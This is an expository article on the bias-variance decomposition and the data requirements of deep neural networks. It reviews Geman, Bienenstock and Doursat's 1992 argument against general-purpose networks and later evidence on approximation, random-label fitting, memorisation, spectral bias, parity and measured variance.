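# Bias, variance and data requirements of deep neural networks, and their record on high-dimensional problems

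## Bias, variance and the 1992 case against general-purpose networks

A deep neural network is a computer model built from layers of simple numerical units that learns from examples rather than following hand-written rules. Such networks recognise objects in photographs, transcribe speech and produce text. Statisticians use two quantities, bias and variance, to describe the error of any method that learns from examples. Bias is the gap between the truth and the method's average prediction across all the training sets it might have been given. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to the next.

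For decades, the usual view was that neural networks have low bias because they can fit almost any relation between inputs and outputs, and high variance because this flexibility makes them depend heavily on their particular training examples. On this view, only a very large training set can reduce the variance. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) gave the best-known statement of this view in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, and predicted on that basis that general-purpose networks would not get far on hard problems of perception.

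### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a training set consists of pairs, each containing an input and its desired output. The input might be the 256 pixels of a small image, and the output the handwritten digit it shows. A learning procedure, which statisticians call an estimator, uses the training set to produce a prediction rule. This rule gives an output for any input, including inputs outside the training set. When outputs are numbers, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction is the squared error, the square of the difference between the predicted and desired outputs.

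A rule's error on its own training examples is a poor guide to its quality, since a lookup table would score perfectly. Researchers therefore hold some examples back from training and measure the average error on those. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh treat this test error as an estimate of the error on all future cases from the same source. The estimate assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from identical distributions, which *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives as the standard assumption. Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training set in a way that raises error on new data. A rule that reproduces every training example has therefore overfitted only if doing so makes its predictions on other examples worse.

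A feedforward network is a prediction rule that passes numbers through successive layers of units, from input to output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In the networks of 1992 this function was usually a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A layer's width is its number of units, and a network's depth is its number of layers. Geman and colleagues used a single hidden layer, while today's deep networks have many.

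Training starts from small random weights. The network makes its predictions for the training examples, and the squared errors give a total. Backpropagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to find how much that total would change with a slight change in each weight. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

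The cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. It is not guaranteed to find the best weights, and two runs from different starting points can produce different networks.

### How the error divides

Take one fixed input. Let t be the true average output there, and let p be the prediction that a method makes after training on one particular training set. Another training set of the same size would have led to another p. Let m be the average of p over all the training sets that might have turned up. The distance of any single prediction from the truth then splits into two steps:

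p − t = (p − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives three terms: (p − m)², (m − t)², and the cross term 2(p − m)(m − t). Now average over training sets. In the cross term, m − t is a constant, while p − m averages to zero because m is the mean of p, so the whole term vanishes. What remains is

average of (p − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (p − m)²

The first piece on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance.

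Suppose the true value is 6, and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 4, 7 and 10. The average prediction is 7, so the bias is 1 and the squared bias is also 1. The predictions differ from their average by 3, 0 and 3, so the variance is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. Squared bias and variance add up to 7, which is also the mean of the squared errors 4, 1 and 16. Nearly all of this error comes from variance. A method that ignored its data and always predicted 8 would have a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error would be 4 instead of 7, although its average prediction is further from the truth.

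Real outcomes also scatter around t for reasons that no input reveals. If this noise averages zero, has variance σ² and is unrelated to the training set, the same algebra adds one more term, and the expected squared error on a fresh outcome becomes

σ² + squared bias + variance

No method can remove the first term. With noise of variance 2, the erratic method in the example would have an expected error of 9 and the stubborn one 6.

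This formula is an identity that holds for every estimator, but it does not imply that variance must rise when bias falls. In *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal (2019) argues, against many textbooks, that this further claim, the bias-variance tradeoff, needs its own evidence. The idea of a tradeoff is older than machine learning. The statistician Ulf Grenander wrote of an "uncertainty principle" of this sort in the early 1950s. Neal also points out that the simple sum is specific to squared error. Other measures, such as the share of wrong classifications, do not split as cleanly.

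### Few neighbours or many

Nearest-neighbour averaging shows why the bias-variance tradeoff is appealing. To predict the output for a new input, it finds the k closest training inputs and averages their outputs. It needs essentially no training, and k is its only setting.

With k = 1, the prediction copies the output of the closest example, including its noise. With k = 10, the noise in the ten outputs partly cancels. If the noise is independent with variance σ², it contributes σ²/k to the variance of the prediction, so using ten neighbours cuts that contribution to a tenth. But the tenth neighbour is further away than the first, and the true function may have a different value there. When k equals the size of the training set, the prediction for every input is the overall average, which hardly varies from one training set to another but is useless for most problems.

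Carnegie Mellon's *k-Nearest Neighbors* (2022), a course handout, works out what happens to the error as the training set grows without limit. For any fixed k, the neighbours get closer to the new input and the error due to their distance disappears. The total error approaches σ²(1 + 1/k), which is twice the unavoidable noise for one neighbour and 1.1 times for ten. A very large k would therefore be best with unlimited data, but with limited data the neighbours would be too far away. The notes also warn against choosing k by its fit to the training set. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so k = 1 always has zero training error and would always be chosen.

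The tradeoff is common, but it can fail even in this simple case, with a method that long predates deep learning. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, notes that the standard argument considers predictions for the training inputs themselves, with freshly drawn outputs. Using one neighbour then gives no bias, because the nearest neighbour is the training point itself. A new input has no such exact match. Its nearest neighbour lies off to one side, so an average over several neighbours on different sides can land closer to the truth. Curth simulated a curved function of five variables with 100 training points. On new inputs, going from one neighbour towards ten lowered both variance and bias. Beyond that range, adding neighbours lowered variance but raised bias.

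### The argument of 1992

Geman and colleagues began by classing feedforward networks as nonparametric methods, a family statisticians already knew, provided that the number of hidden units may grow with the training set. A parametric method assumes the form of the answer in advance, such as a straight line, and uses the data to estimate a few numbers. A small training set is enough if the assumption is right, but no amount of data will remove the error resulting from a wrong one, because the method can only converge on the best fit of the assumed form. A nonparametric method, such as nearest neighbours, does not fix the form in advance.

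Methods of the second group are consistent, meaning that for essentially any problem, their predictions approach the best possible ones as the training set grows to infinity. Much of the excitement about neural networks around 1990 drew on such results. A network could in principle learn speech or vision from raw data, without anyone working out the rules.

"Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" objected that general-purpose networks approach the best possible predictor too slowly as the training set grows. It argued that a machine versatile enough to approximate a broad range of input-output relations must be sensitive to the accidents of its training data, so "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". Such a machine therefore needs a very large training set, and faster hardware does not supply more examples. A setting such as k in nearest-neighbour methods or the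 number of hidden units in a network allows a compromise between bias and variance. It can be chosen by cross-validation, which leaves examples out of training one at a time and tests on them. But the best compromise for a given amount of data may still be a bad predictor. To remove both bias and variance, the training set has to grow without limit, and the method has to become more flexible as it does, though not too fast.

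As an example, they imagined a machine that could read any unambiguous handwritten character, written with any tool on any surface, at any size and position, and under any lighting. By definition, people read such characters without mistakes, so a consistent learning method would also approach zero errors as its training set grew. But the training set would have to cover all those variations in combination, and they judged that a set that large could exist only in theory. They linked the difficulty to what the mathematician Richard Bellman had called the curse of dimensionality, the explosive growth in the number of possible inputs as each input contains more numbers.

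They put the same point in terms of interpolation, in the everyday sense of filling in between examples, and extrapolation. On easy problems, new cases fall among the training examples, but on hard ones the examples are so sparse that nearly every new case lies outside what they cover, and the method has to extrapolate. General-purpose methods do this by a generic principle such as smoothness, which usually gives the wrong answer. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a wave, and we add more periods to it without adding examples. Eventually the examples no longer reveal the wave, and only a method designed to look for periodic patterns will find it.

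They accepted that nonparametric methods worked on some tasks. General Motors had used one, a procedure that grows decision trees, to study a casting process with 80 variables and only 470 examples, and had cut its scrap rate by more than 75 per cent. They attributed this success to the company's modest aim, which was to find a region of settings where castings usually succeed, rather than the whole relation between settings and success. Loan assessment was also feasible, with about 20 variables per applicant and many thousands of past loans.

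Brains learn quickly. Children, for example, often remember a new word after hearing it once or twice. Geman and colleagues took this as support for their case rather than an objection to it, since in their view brains do not start as blank slates. A designer can escape the dilemma by giving up generality and deliberately introducing a bias that does no harm on the problem at hand. If the permitted functions are few but still include a good approximation to the truth, variance drops and the squared bias stays small.

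Such built-in leanings are now called inductive bias, which is a learning method's tendency to favor some solutions over others that also agree with the data. The term is easy to confuse with bias in the error formula. An inductive bias that suits the task can lower the variance without moving the average prediction away from the correct value, while one that does not suit the task adds to the bias in the error formula.

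The argument is weak where it infers how sensitive the trained function is to the data from the range of functions the network could represent. The inference holds if training picks more or less arbitrarily among the functions that fit. If training reliably favours some of them, the range of possible functions is a poor guide to variance. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat came close to this point when they compared a large network to a polynomial of higher degree than the number of data points. Many such polynomials fit the data perfectly, and the outcome may depend critically on the algorithm and its starting point. They counted this dependence as a source of variance and did not consider that the algorithm's choice might be a good one.

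The theory of the time was inconclusive. Mathematical bounds on the number of examples a network needs were prohibitively large, but Geman and colleagues acknowledged that these were worst-case results and might be improved somewhat.

### What the experiments found

Their first experiments used inputs with two coordinates, so they could print the results as pictures. A sine wave divided a rectangle into an upper and a lower part, and the network had to output +0.9 for points above the wave and −0.9 for points below. In a noisy version, each point took its class from a random spot within one unit of it, so points near the wave had a nearly equal chance of either label. They independently drew 100 training sets, each with 50 examples from each class, and trained a network on each set for 3,000 steps. Because they knew the true function, they could compute bias and variance directly from the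 definitions.

On the noisy task, networks with five hidden units had a variance of about 0.13 and a squared bias of about 0.05, so more than two thirds of their avoidable error came from variance. In the pictures, two networks trained on different training sets had visibly different boundaries, while the average of all 100 networks was close to the true surface except at the peaks and troughs of the wave and the far ends of the rectangle.

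The best network size depended on the noise in the labels. A single hidden unit did best when labels were noisy, and 15 units did best when they were exact. The best number of nearest neighbours also varied with noise, from eight or nine for noisy labels to two or three for exact ones.

The second set of experiments used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, each a 16-by-16 grid of black or white pixels. The originals were rather easy to classify because the writers had followed a model for each digit, so Geman and colleagues made the task harder by flipping each pixel with a probability of 20 per cent. They set aside 600 digits for testing and drew training sets of 200 from the other 600, usually 50 sets for each network size. Any two training sets shared about a third of their examples on average, so the measured variance probably understates the variance across independent training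 sets.

A network with four hidden units reached its lowest test error after about 100 training steps. After that, its fit to the training examples kept improving while its predictions for the test digits got worse. Squared bias fell steadily and variance rose. This meets the full definition of overfitting. The network had very few hidden units, but with 256 inputs and ten outputs it still had 1,078 weights, more than five for every training example.

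They then varied the number of hidden units up to 24 and stopped training each network when its total error was lowest. The best squared error, summed over the ten outputs, was about 2, which by their rule of thumb means that roughly 40 per cent of the digits were misclassified. They chose the stopping points using the same error they reported, so this figure is, if anything, too low.

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat concluded from their width experiment that bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units. But their graph shows variance dipping at the largest sizes. They wrote that this was "presumably" due to convergence problems, perhaps together with the decision to stop training early, and ran no experiment to check. Neal re-examined the figures and found that variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the range of widths. It also falls in the noise-free wave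 task, between about 7 and 15 units. The 1992 evidence was therefore good for the claim that variance grows as a network trains for longer on noisy data, but mixed for the claim that it grows with width. Neal's own measurements on much wider networks contradict the claim about width.

A last experiment tested the remedy, this time on clean digits. Ordinary nearest neighbours, which compared two images by counting the pixels that differed, did almost exactly as well as the backpropagation network. Geman and colleagues then replaced the pixel count with a measure of how far one image has to bend to match the other. Under this elastic matching, shifting a digit sideways adds nothing to the distance, and tilting a stroke slightly adds little. The error dropped significantly. Nothing else about the method had changed, so the gain came from what people already knew about handwriting. The result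 shows that a good assumption can help a great deal when examples are few. With only 200 or so digits, the experiment could not show whether a network could have learned the same tolerance from more examples.

### The forecast

Geman and colleagues asked whether bias and variance could both become small, on interesting problems, with training sets of reasonable size and general-purpose methods. Pressed for a yes or a no, they wrote, their answer would be "no rather than yes". Several claims went into that answer, and they can stand or fall separately:

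- As a network gains hidden units, its bias falls and its variance rises.
- Learning a task such as the recognition of objects in real scenes from examples alone is possible in theory and "for all practical matters, not feasible", because it would take too many examples.
- There is no evident reason why hidden layers with adjustable weights should do significantly better than other flexible devices, such as sums of bell-shaped curves. They were sceptical of the hope that networks would generalise better by developing clever internal representations of their own.
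- Important properties must therefore be built in. Experience may tune them later, but finding the right ones is harder than the learning, and more fundamental.

In their forecast, they never said how many examples would count as a "reasonable" number, and their own data set had 1,200 digits. They also didn't say how much structure a network may have before it stops being general-purpose. They cited with approval networks whose designers had restricted the connections to suit the task, including the zip-code reader that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989. They regarded the advantage of such designs as evidence for their view, so a success that depends on a well-chosen architecture does not refute it. To do that, a network would have to start from raw inputs, with little knowledge of the task in its design, and master a hard perceptual problem from a training set that people can collect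 in practice.

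## Why bias is low: what deep networks can represent and fit

The 1992 argument starts from the premise that a large network has low bias. That premise bundles together three claims, and each can fail while the others hold:

- Approximation: some setting of the weights makes the network compute something close to the true relation.
- Optimisation: gradient descent, the repeated small steps down the slope of the error, reaches weights that fit the training examples well.
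- Statistical bias: the trained network is right on average over training sets.

Only the last of these is bias in the sense of the error formula. Theorists often divide the error differently. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) bound a trained network's excess error by a sum of three terms. Approximation error is the shortfall of the best network of the given kind. Optimisation error is the gap between the fit that training reached and the best possible fit to the training set. Statistical error comes from judging networks on a finite sample. None of these terms is the same as bias. Approximation and optimisation failures usually show up as bias because they recur from one training set to the next, but a network that fits every training set perfectly can also be biased if it makes the same mistake between the examples each time.

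### Universal approximation

The usual support for the approximation claim is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved for sigmoid units in the late 1980s. It concerns a continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of d-dimensional space. In the form that Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gives, for any tolerance ε above zero there is a network with one hidden layer,

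φ(x) = c + w₁σ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + w_Nσ(a_N·x + b_N)

that differs from f by less than ε everywhere in the region. N is the width, aᵢ and bᵢ are the input weights and the constant of unit i, wᵢ is its weight in the output, and σ is the fixed function that every unit applies. The sigmoid is not essential. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024) credits the most general result to Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken, who proved that any continuous σ will do unless it is a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree k still has degree at most k, however many units contribute.

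With a single input, the theorem holds because sigmoids can be combined into a staircase that follows f as closely as desired. A very large input weight makes a sigmoid so steep that it is practically a step. Subtracting a second step slightly to the right of the first leaves a bump that is flat over a short interval and zero elsewhere. Bumps placed side by side, each with the height f has there, form the staircase. Each interval takes two hidden units, according to the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024). If f never changes faster than its input does, 50 intervals between 0 and 1 keep the error to about 0.01, so 100 units are enough. With ten inputs, a grid of the same fineness has 50¹⁰ cells, or roughly 10¹⁷.

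Halverson points out that the theorem leaves open how many units a given accuracy requires and how to find the weights. Later work has partly answered the question of size, and the answer depends heavily on what is assumed about f. Jiao and colleagues review the main results. If f is known only to have s bounded derivatives, the error of Dmitry Yarotsky's construction with P parameters shrinks roughly as P^(−s/d). For s = 2 and d = 100, halving the error multiplies the number of parameters by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Andrew Barron had earlier studied functions whose Fourier transform satisfies a condition that limits rapid oscillation. For these functions, the error shrinks as N^(−1/2) in any dimension, so quadrupling the number of units N halves the error. Extra layers can also greatly reduce the network size needed when the target is a composition of simpler functions.

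Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, proved that a hidden layer with (n+d)!/(n!d!) units can approximate any polynomial of degree d in n variables to any accuracy. For the 1992 digits, which have 256 pixels each, the formula gives 33,153 units for quadratics and about 2.9 million for cubics.

Universality is a weak explanation of what deep networks achieve because it is so common. Polynomials, for example, are universal too. Chong also showed that a network is still universal, with probability 1, if its first-layer weights are drawn at random from a suitable range and then fixed, so a network can be universal without learning anything in its hidden layer.

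### Fitting random labels

A training set is finite, and matching f at n points is much easier than matching it everywhere. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave a short construction for matching n points. It uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, and which have largely replaced sigmoids. The construction projects the n training inputs onto a line on which no two coincide and numbers them from left to right. The network has one hidden unit per example, and unit j outputs zero for every point to the left of point j and starts rising just before point j. Only unit 1 responds to the first example, so its output weight can be set to produce the first label. The second example activates units 1 and 2. The weight of unit 1 is already fixed, so the weight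 of unit 2 is set to make up the difference, and so on through the last example. The network has 2n + d weights, where d is the number of values in each input, and it can reproduce any set of labels. For 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each, that is 102,352 weights, while the smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on such images had 1.2 million.

Their experiments tested whether ordinary training finds such a fit. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a class drawn at random, and left the training settings unchanged. Two of the architectures, Inception and AlexNet, were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters all over the image. The other two were fully connected networks. The table gives accuracies in per cent, without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

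| Network | Training set, random labels | Test set, random labels | Test set, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 9.78 | 85.75 |
| Small AlexNet | 99.82 | 9.86 | 76.07 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 10.48 | 52.39 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 99.34 | 10.61 | 50.51 |

Test accuracy on random labels was 10 per cent, no better than guessing. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on true labels. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels without being retuned for the task. At least one network, AlexNet with weight decay, failed to converge on random labels.

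These results ruled out a family of explanations for why networks predict well on new data. Classical learning theory bounds test error by training error plus a term that grows with the model's capacity (the range of functions it can produce) and shrinks with the number of examples. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, closely resembles the experiment. It measures how well the best-fitting function in the model's range agrees with labels of +1 or −1 assigned to the training inputs by coin flip, averaged over many rounds of flips. A model that can match every such set of labels scores 1, and the bound then allows any test error.

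Comparing the two Inception runs makes the same point without the formalism. Both used the same architecture, images, number of examples and training procedure, but the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 points with random labels and 14 with true ones. A bound that depends only on these shared factors has to allow for a 90-point gap in both cases, so it cannot explain the 14-point gap. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in reverse that if the networks had been simple in effect, they would have had a high training error on random labels. Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the outcome, cannot explain the smaller gap either, because its definition ignores the labels.

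The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular weights that training reached. Some of the analyses that Jiao and colleagues review limit the size of the weights instead of their number, and such bounds can remain informative when a network has more parameters than training examples. The experiment confirms the 1992 premise that large networks can fit almost anything, but it does not establish how well they predict.

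### Bits per parameter

For language models, which assign probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), researchers have put a number on the capacity to memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models of the GPT-2 design on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence carries 704. A model's probabilities also define a compression code, in which a sequence of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. For N sequences,

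bits memorised = 704 × N − length of the data in the trained model's code

Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so every bit a model saves in encoding them must come from memorisation. For each model, Morris and colleagues repeated the training with larger and larger datasets until the total number of bits memorised stopped rising, and took the maximum as the model's capacity.

Models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when each parameter was a 16-bit number, with a range of 2.86 to 3.94 across model shapes. With 32-bit numbers the average was 3.83, so doubling the memory used for each parameter increased the information stored by only 9 per cent. These figures are lower bounds, since the models might have stored more with better training.

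The number of bits a network can store per parameter depends on the set-up. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter using made-up facts instead of random tokens. A random-label test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8. Training time also matters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applied a stricter measure to small trainable add-ons for existing language models, counting only sequences whose code fell below 704 bits. For several models, measured capacity on the largest dataset was zero because no sequence reached that threshold within 16,000 steps. The evidence that capacity is roughly proportional to parameter count is stronger than the evidence for any particular figure.

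By this measure, fitting random labels on CIFAR-10 took only a small part of the network's capacity. Fifty thousand labels with ten possible values carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of the 1.65 million parameters in the small Inception network. Large language models, by contrast, train on far more data than they can store. Morris and colleagues cite one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about 7 terabytes. If 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store only 3.6 gigabytes, so it can't fit its data well by memorising it and has to find regularities that many passages share.

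### Slow variation before fast

A function can be written as a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes over the range of inputs. Neural networks tend to fit the low frequencies first, which is known as spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fit the low frequencies first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency one.

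Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the rate. In a very wide network the weights barely move during training, and the predictions change almost as a linear system would. The remaining error then splits into components that shrink independently:

component k after t steps = (1 − ηλₖ)ᵗ × component k at the start

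Here η is the step size and λₖ, an eigenvalue of the system, is how strongly training acts on component k. The eigenvalues differ because a weight change that corrects the prediction at one input also shifts it at neighbouring inputs. These corrections reinforce one another when neighbouring errors have the same sign, and largely cancel when the error alternates rapidly. For inputs spread evenly around a circle, λₖ falls as 1/k², so the training time for component k should grow as k².

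In measurements, the time to bring the error down to 5 per cent grew as the frequency k to a power between 1.94 and 2.15, close to the predicted 2, both in shallow networks and in networks with five and ten hidden layers. In a separate run on a sum of two waves, the network fitted the wave with frequency 4 after 50 epochs (passes through the data) but the whole function, including frequency 14, only after about 22,000. That gap is far larger than the factor of 12 the square law predicts, so the run is better evidence for the order in which frequencies are learned than for the rate. On the surface of a sphere the time grew roughly as k³, and the theory predicts steeper growth with each added dimension.

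In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found spectral bias beyond toy problems, in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is also a problem in scientific computing, where, according to *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025), networks have difficulty with equations whose solutions mix a wide range of frequencies.

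If training stops before the networks learn the fast-varying components of the target function, networks trained on different training sets all miss these components in the same way, and averaging their predictions does not recover them. This error is bias in the strict sense, even though the model could represent the function. The bias is small when the target function varies slowly and the noise varies fast, but large when the target is the many-period wave that Geman and colleagues described.

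### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. In the learning problem, each example is a random string of d bits, labelled +1 or −1 by the parity of the bits in a secret subset of positions, which is the same for every example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, enough to represent the parity of any subset. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 the network did no better than guessing within any reasonable training time.

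Parities are hard to learn from the gradient, the list of slopes that training follows. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so a nearly correct subset predicts no better than any other wrong one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that at any setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across the 2ᵈ possible targets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G limits how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. For d = 30, 2ᵈ is about a billion, so the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is correct, and a wider or deeper network doesn't change that. Other methods solve the problem easily. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination recovers the subset from little more than d examples.

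*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this failure to any collection of targets that are almost pairwise independent, unless the input distribution is carefully tuned. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses parity to show that gradient descent on the full training set cannot learn, in a practical number of steps, every function that a modest ReLU network can represent. This second result concerns the worst target, and most targets may still be easy to learn.

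Gradient descent does succeed when the secret subset is small. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes work by Barak and colleagues in which the relevant positions gradually gain weight during a long plateau with no visible improvement. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that a network trained on one example at a time can learn parities and anything else an efficient algorithm can learn. But their proof relies on specially constructed starting weights that make the network imitate that algorithm, and nobody trains networks that way in practice.

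### Capacity and measured bias

When "low bias" describes a network's capacity, it means that good weights exist or that training error can reach zero. Measuring whether bias is actually low requires training the network repeatedly on different training sets, as in the 1992 wave experiment.

A network can fit its training points exactly even when it cannot represent the function they came from. Basri and colleagues removed the constants bᵢ from a network with 2,000 hidden units and trained only its output weights on 51 points from the curve cos(3θ). The network passed through every point but was badly wrong between them, and more points would not have fixed this because the network cannot produce that frequency without the constants.

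Random labels and large parities are opposite extremes of measured bias. When labels are random, the true average output for every image is one tenth for each class. A network that memorises one random labelling is far from that average, but its predictions over many labellings average out to it, so its bias is close to zero and nearly all of its avoidable error is variance. On large parities, the average prediction is unrelated to the target, so the mean squared bias is 1 or more on labels of ±1, even though the network has the capacity to be exactly right. Bias on natural images lies somewhere between these extremes and has to be measured. When Neal trained networks of increasing width on image data, the measured bias fell.

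## How far predictions vary with the training set and the random seed

The 1992 argument also requires flexible networks to have high variance. Researchers test this by training the same network many times and comparing the results.

### Measuring variance

Researchers usually have only one training set. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, made several out of one by cutting it up. Their main experiment used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10:

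1. Divide the photographs at random into two halves of 25,000, and train one copy of the network on each half.
2. For each test image, average the two outputs, which are lists of ten class probabilities.
3. Add up the squared distances of the outputs from this average, and divide by the number of copies minus one.
4. Average the result over all test images, and again over three random divisions of the data. This is the variance.
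5. Subtract the variance from the mean squared error to get the squared bias.

If the two copies put the probability that a photograph shows a cat at 0.9 and 0.5, each output is 0.2 away from the average of 0.7, and the squared distances add up to 0.08. Dividing this sum by one gives a variance estimate of 0.08. Dividing by two would give too low an estimate, because two outputs always lie closer to their own average than to the average over all possible training sets. When Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure on two separate parts of the data, the variance estimates differed by about 3 per cent and the bias estimates by less than 1 per cent.

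The drawback is that each copy trains on only half of the data. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) instead built 50 training sets of the original size for each network width by drawing examples at random with replacement. Each set repeats some examples and misses about 37 per cent of them, so the spread of predictions across these sets only approximates the spread across fresh ones. Both groups treated the test labels as the truth, so any noise in them counts as bias.

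### Fixed or fresh inputs

Theorists often keep the training inputs fixed and redraw only their noisy labels, because this simplifies the mathematics. The total error is the same on average as with entirely new training sets, but it is split differently between bias and variance.

One-nearest-neighbour prediction with noise-free labels shows how the split between bias and variance depends on whether the training inputs are fixed. If they are fixed, a new input always has the same nearest neighbour, so the prediction never varies and all of the error is bias. If the training inputs are drawn afresh each time, the nearest neighbour is sometimes on one side of the new input and sometimes on the other, so the prediction varies and much of the error becomes variance.

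Fixing the inputs therefore increases bias and reduces variance. Yang and colleagues use this to explain why their measurements differ from earlier theory. Theorists who fixed the inputs had found that bias and variance can both peak as a model grows, but the bias measured with new training sets fell steadily. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat drew new training sets in their wave experiment, so drawing new sets is also the fair way to test their claim.

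### Separating the training set from the seed

Two copies of a network usually differ in their random seed as well as their data. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which training uses the examples. To separate the two influences, Neal and colleagues trained networks with several seeds on each of several training sets and applied a standard identity:

total variance = average over training sets of (variance across seeds) + variance across training sets of (average over seeds)

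Seed variance is the part of the variance that comes from seeds, and sampling variance is the part that comes from training sets. Suppose a network trained with two different seeds predicts 4 and 6 after training on one set, and 8 and 10 after training on another. The variance across seeds is 1 for both sets, so the seed variance is 1. The averages over seeds are 5 and 9, so the sampling variance is 4. These add up to 5, which is the variance of all four predictions around their average of 7.

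To separate sampling variance from seed variance, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width, using ten seeds for each of ten training sets. An average over ten seeds still contains a tenth of the seed variance, so without a correction the method slightly overstates sampling variance.

### Wider networks

Neal and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer and no regularisation such as weight decay, and usually kept training long after the networks had fitted every example. Both bias and total variance fell as width increased on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-10. Once the networks had more than enough weights to fit the data, seed variance fell steadily. Sampling variance rose slowly and then levelled off. Geman and colleagues had expected variance to increase with width, and only this slow rise in sampling variance matched that expectation.

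When Neal and colleagues cut the training set to 100 digits, total variance still fell as width increased, but only if they tuned the step size separately for each width. With one step size for all widths, they got a U-shaped curve, and bias no longer fell steadily. They also fitted 100 networks of each width to 80 noisy points from a sine wave. The fitted curves differed visibly at 15 hidden units and nearly coincided at 10,000.

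A linear model shows how variance can stop growing as weights are added. With m training examples, N weights and label noise of variance σ², the average variance at the training inputs is σ²N/m as long as N is no larger than m, so it grows with model size, as in the classical account. If N is larger than m, the examples span at most m directions in the space of weights, and gradient descent moves the weights only in those directions. Label noise then contributes a variance of σ²r/m, where r is the number of those directions, however many weights the model has. In the remaining directions the weights keep their random starting values. Neal and colleagues gave each starting weight a variance of 1/N, so for inputs of a given size the variance from these starting values shrinks as N grows. The calculation covers only the training inputs, and at new inputs the variance can still become very large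 when N is close to m.

Neal and colleagues had reported that variance falls as networks get wider, but Yang and colleagues found that it first rises and then falls. They trained ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network with connections that skip layers, at widths from one-eighth to four times the standard. Bias fell steadily as width increased, and variance was small compared with bias, so the total error also fell throughout. Other architectures and datasets gave the same pattern. The two results are compatible, since Yang and colleagues point out that the rise and fall in variance is also visible in the earlier graphs.

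They reproduced the hump in a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has d inputs and p hidden units, its first layer is random and stays fixed, and its units are linear. The true relation is also linear and free of noise, and training examples are practically unlimited. Let γ = p/d. With almost no regularisation, and error measured as a share of what a constant prediction would leave, the formulas for γ up to 1 reduce to

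squared bias = (1 − γ)²,  variance = γ(1 − γ)

The hidden layer passes on only p of the d directions in the input, chosen at random. A very narrow network misses nearly all of them, whichever are chosen, so its error is bias. At γ = 1/2, each network captures a different half, and variance peaks at 1/4. At γ = 1, nothing is missing, and bias and variance are both zero. Because the data are unlimited, all the variance comes from the random first layer, so it is seed variance. This fits the finding of Neal and colleagues that seed variance is the part that disappears in wide networks.

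### Depth, noisy labels and corrupted images

Adding layers has a different effect from widening them. Yang and colleagues compared ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers and found that deeper networks generally had lower bias and slightly higher variance. The differences in variance were around 0.01, smaller than the reduction in bias, so total error usually fell.

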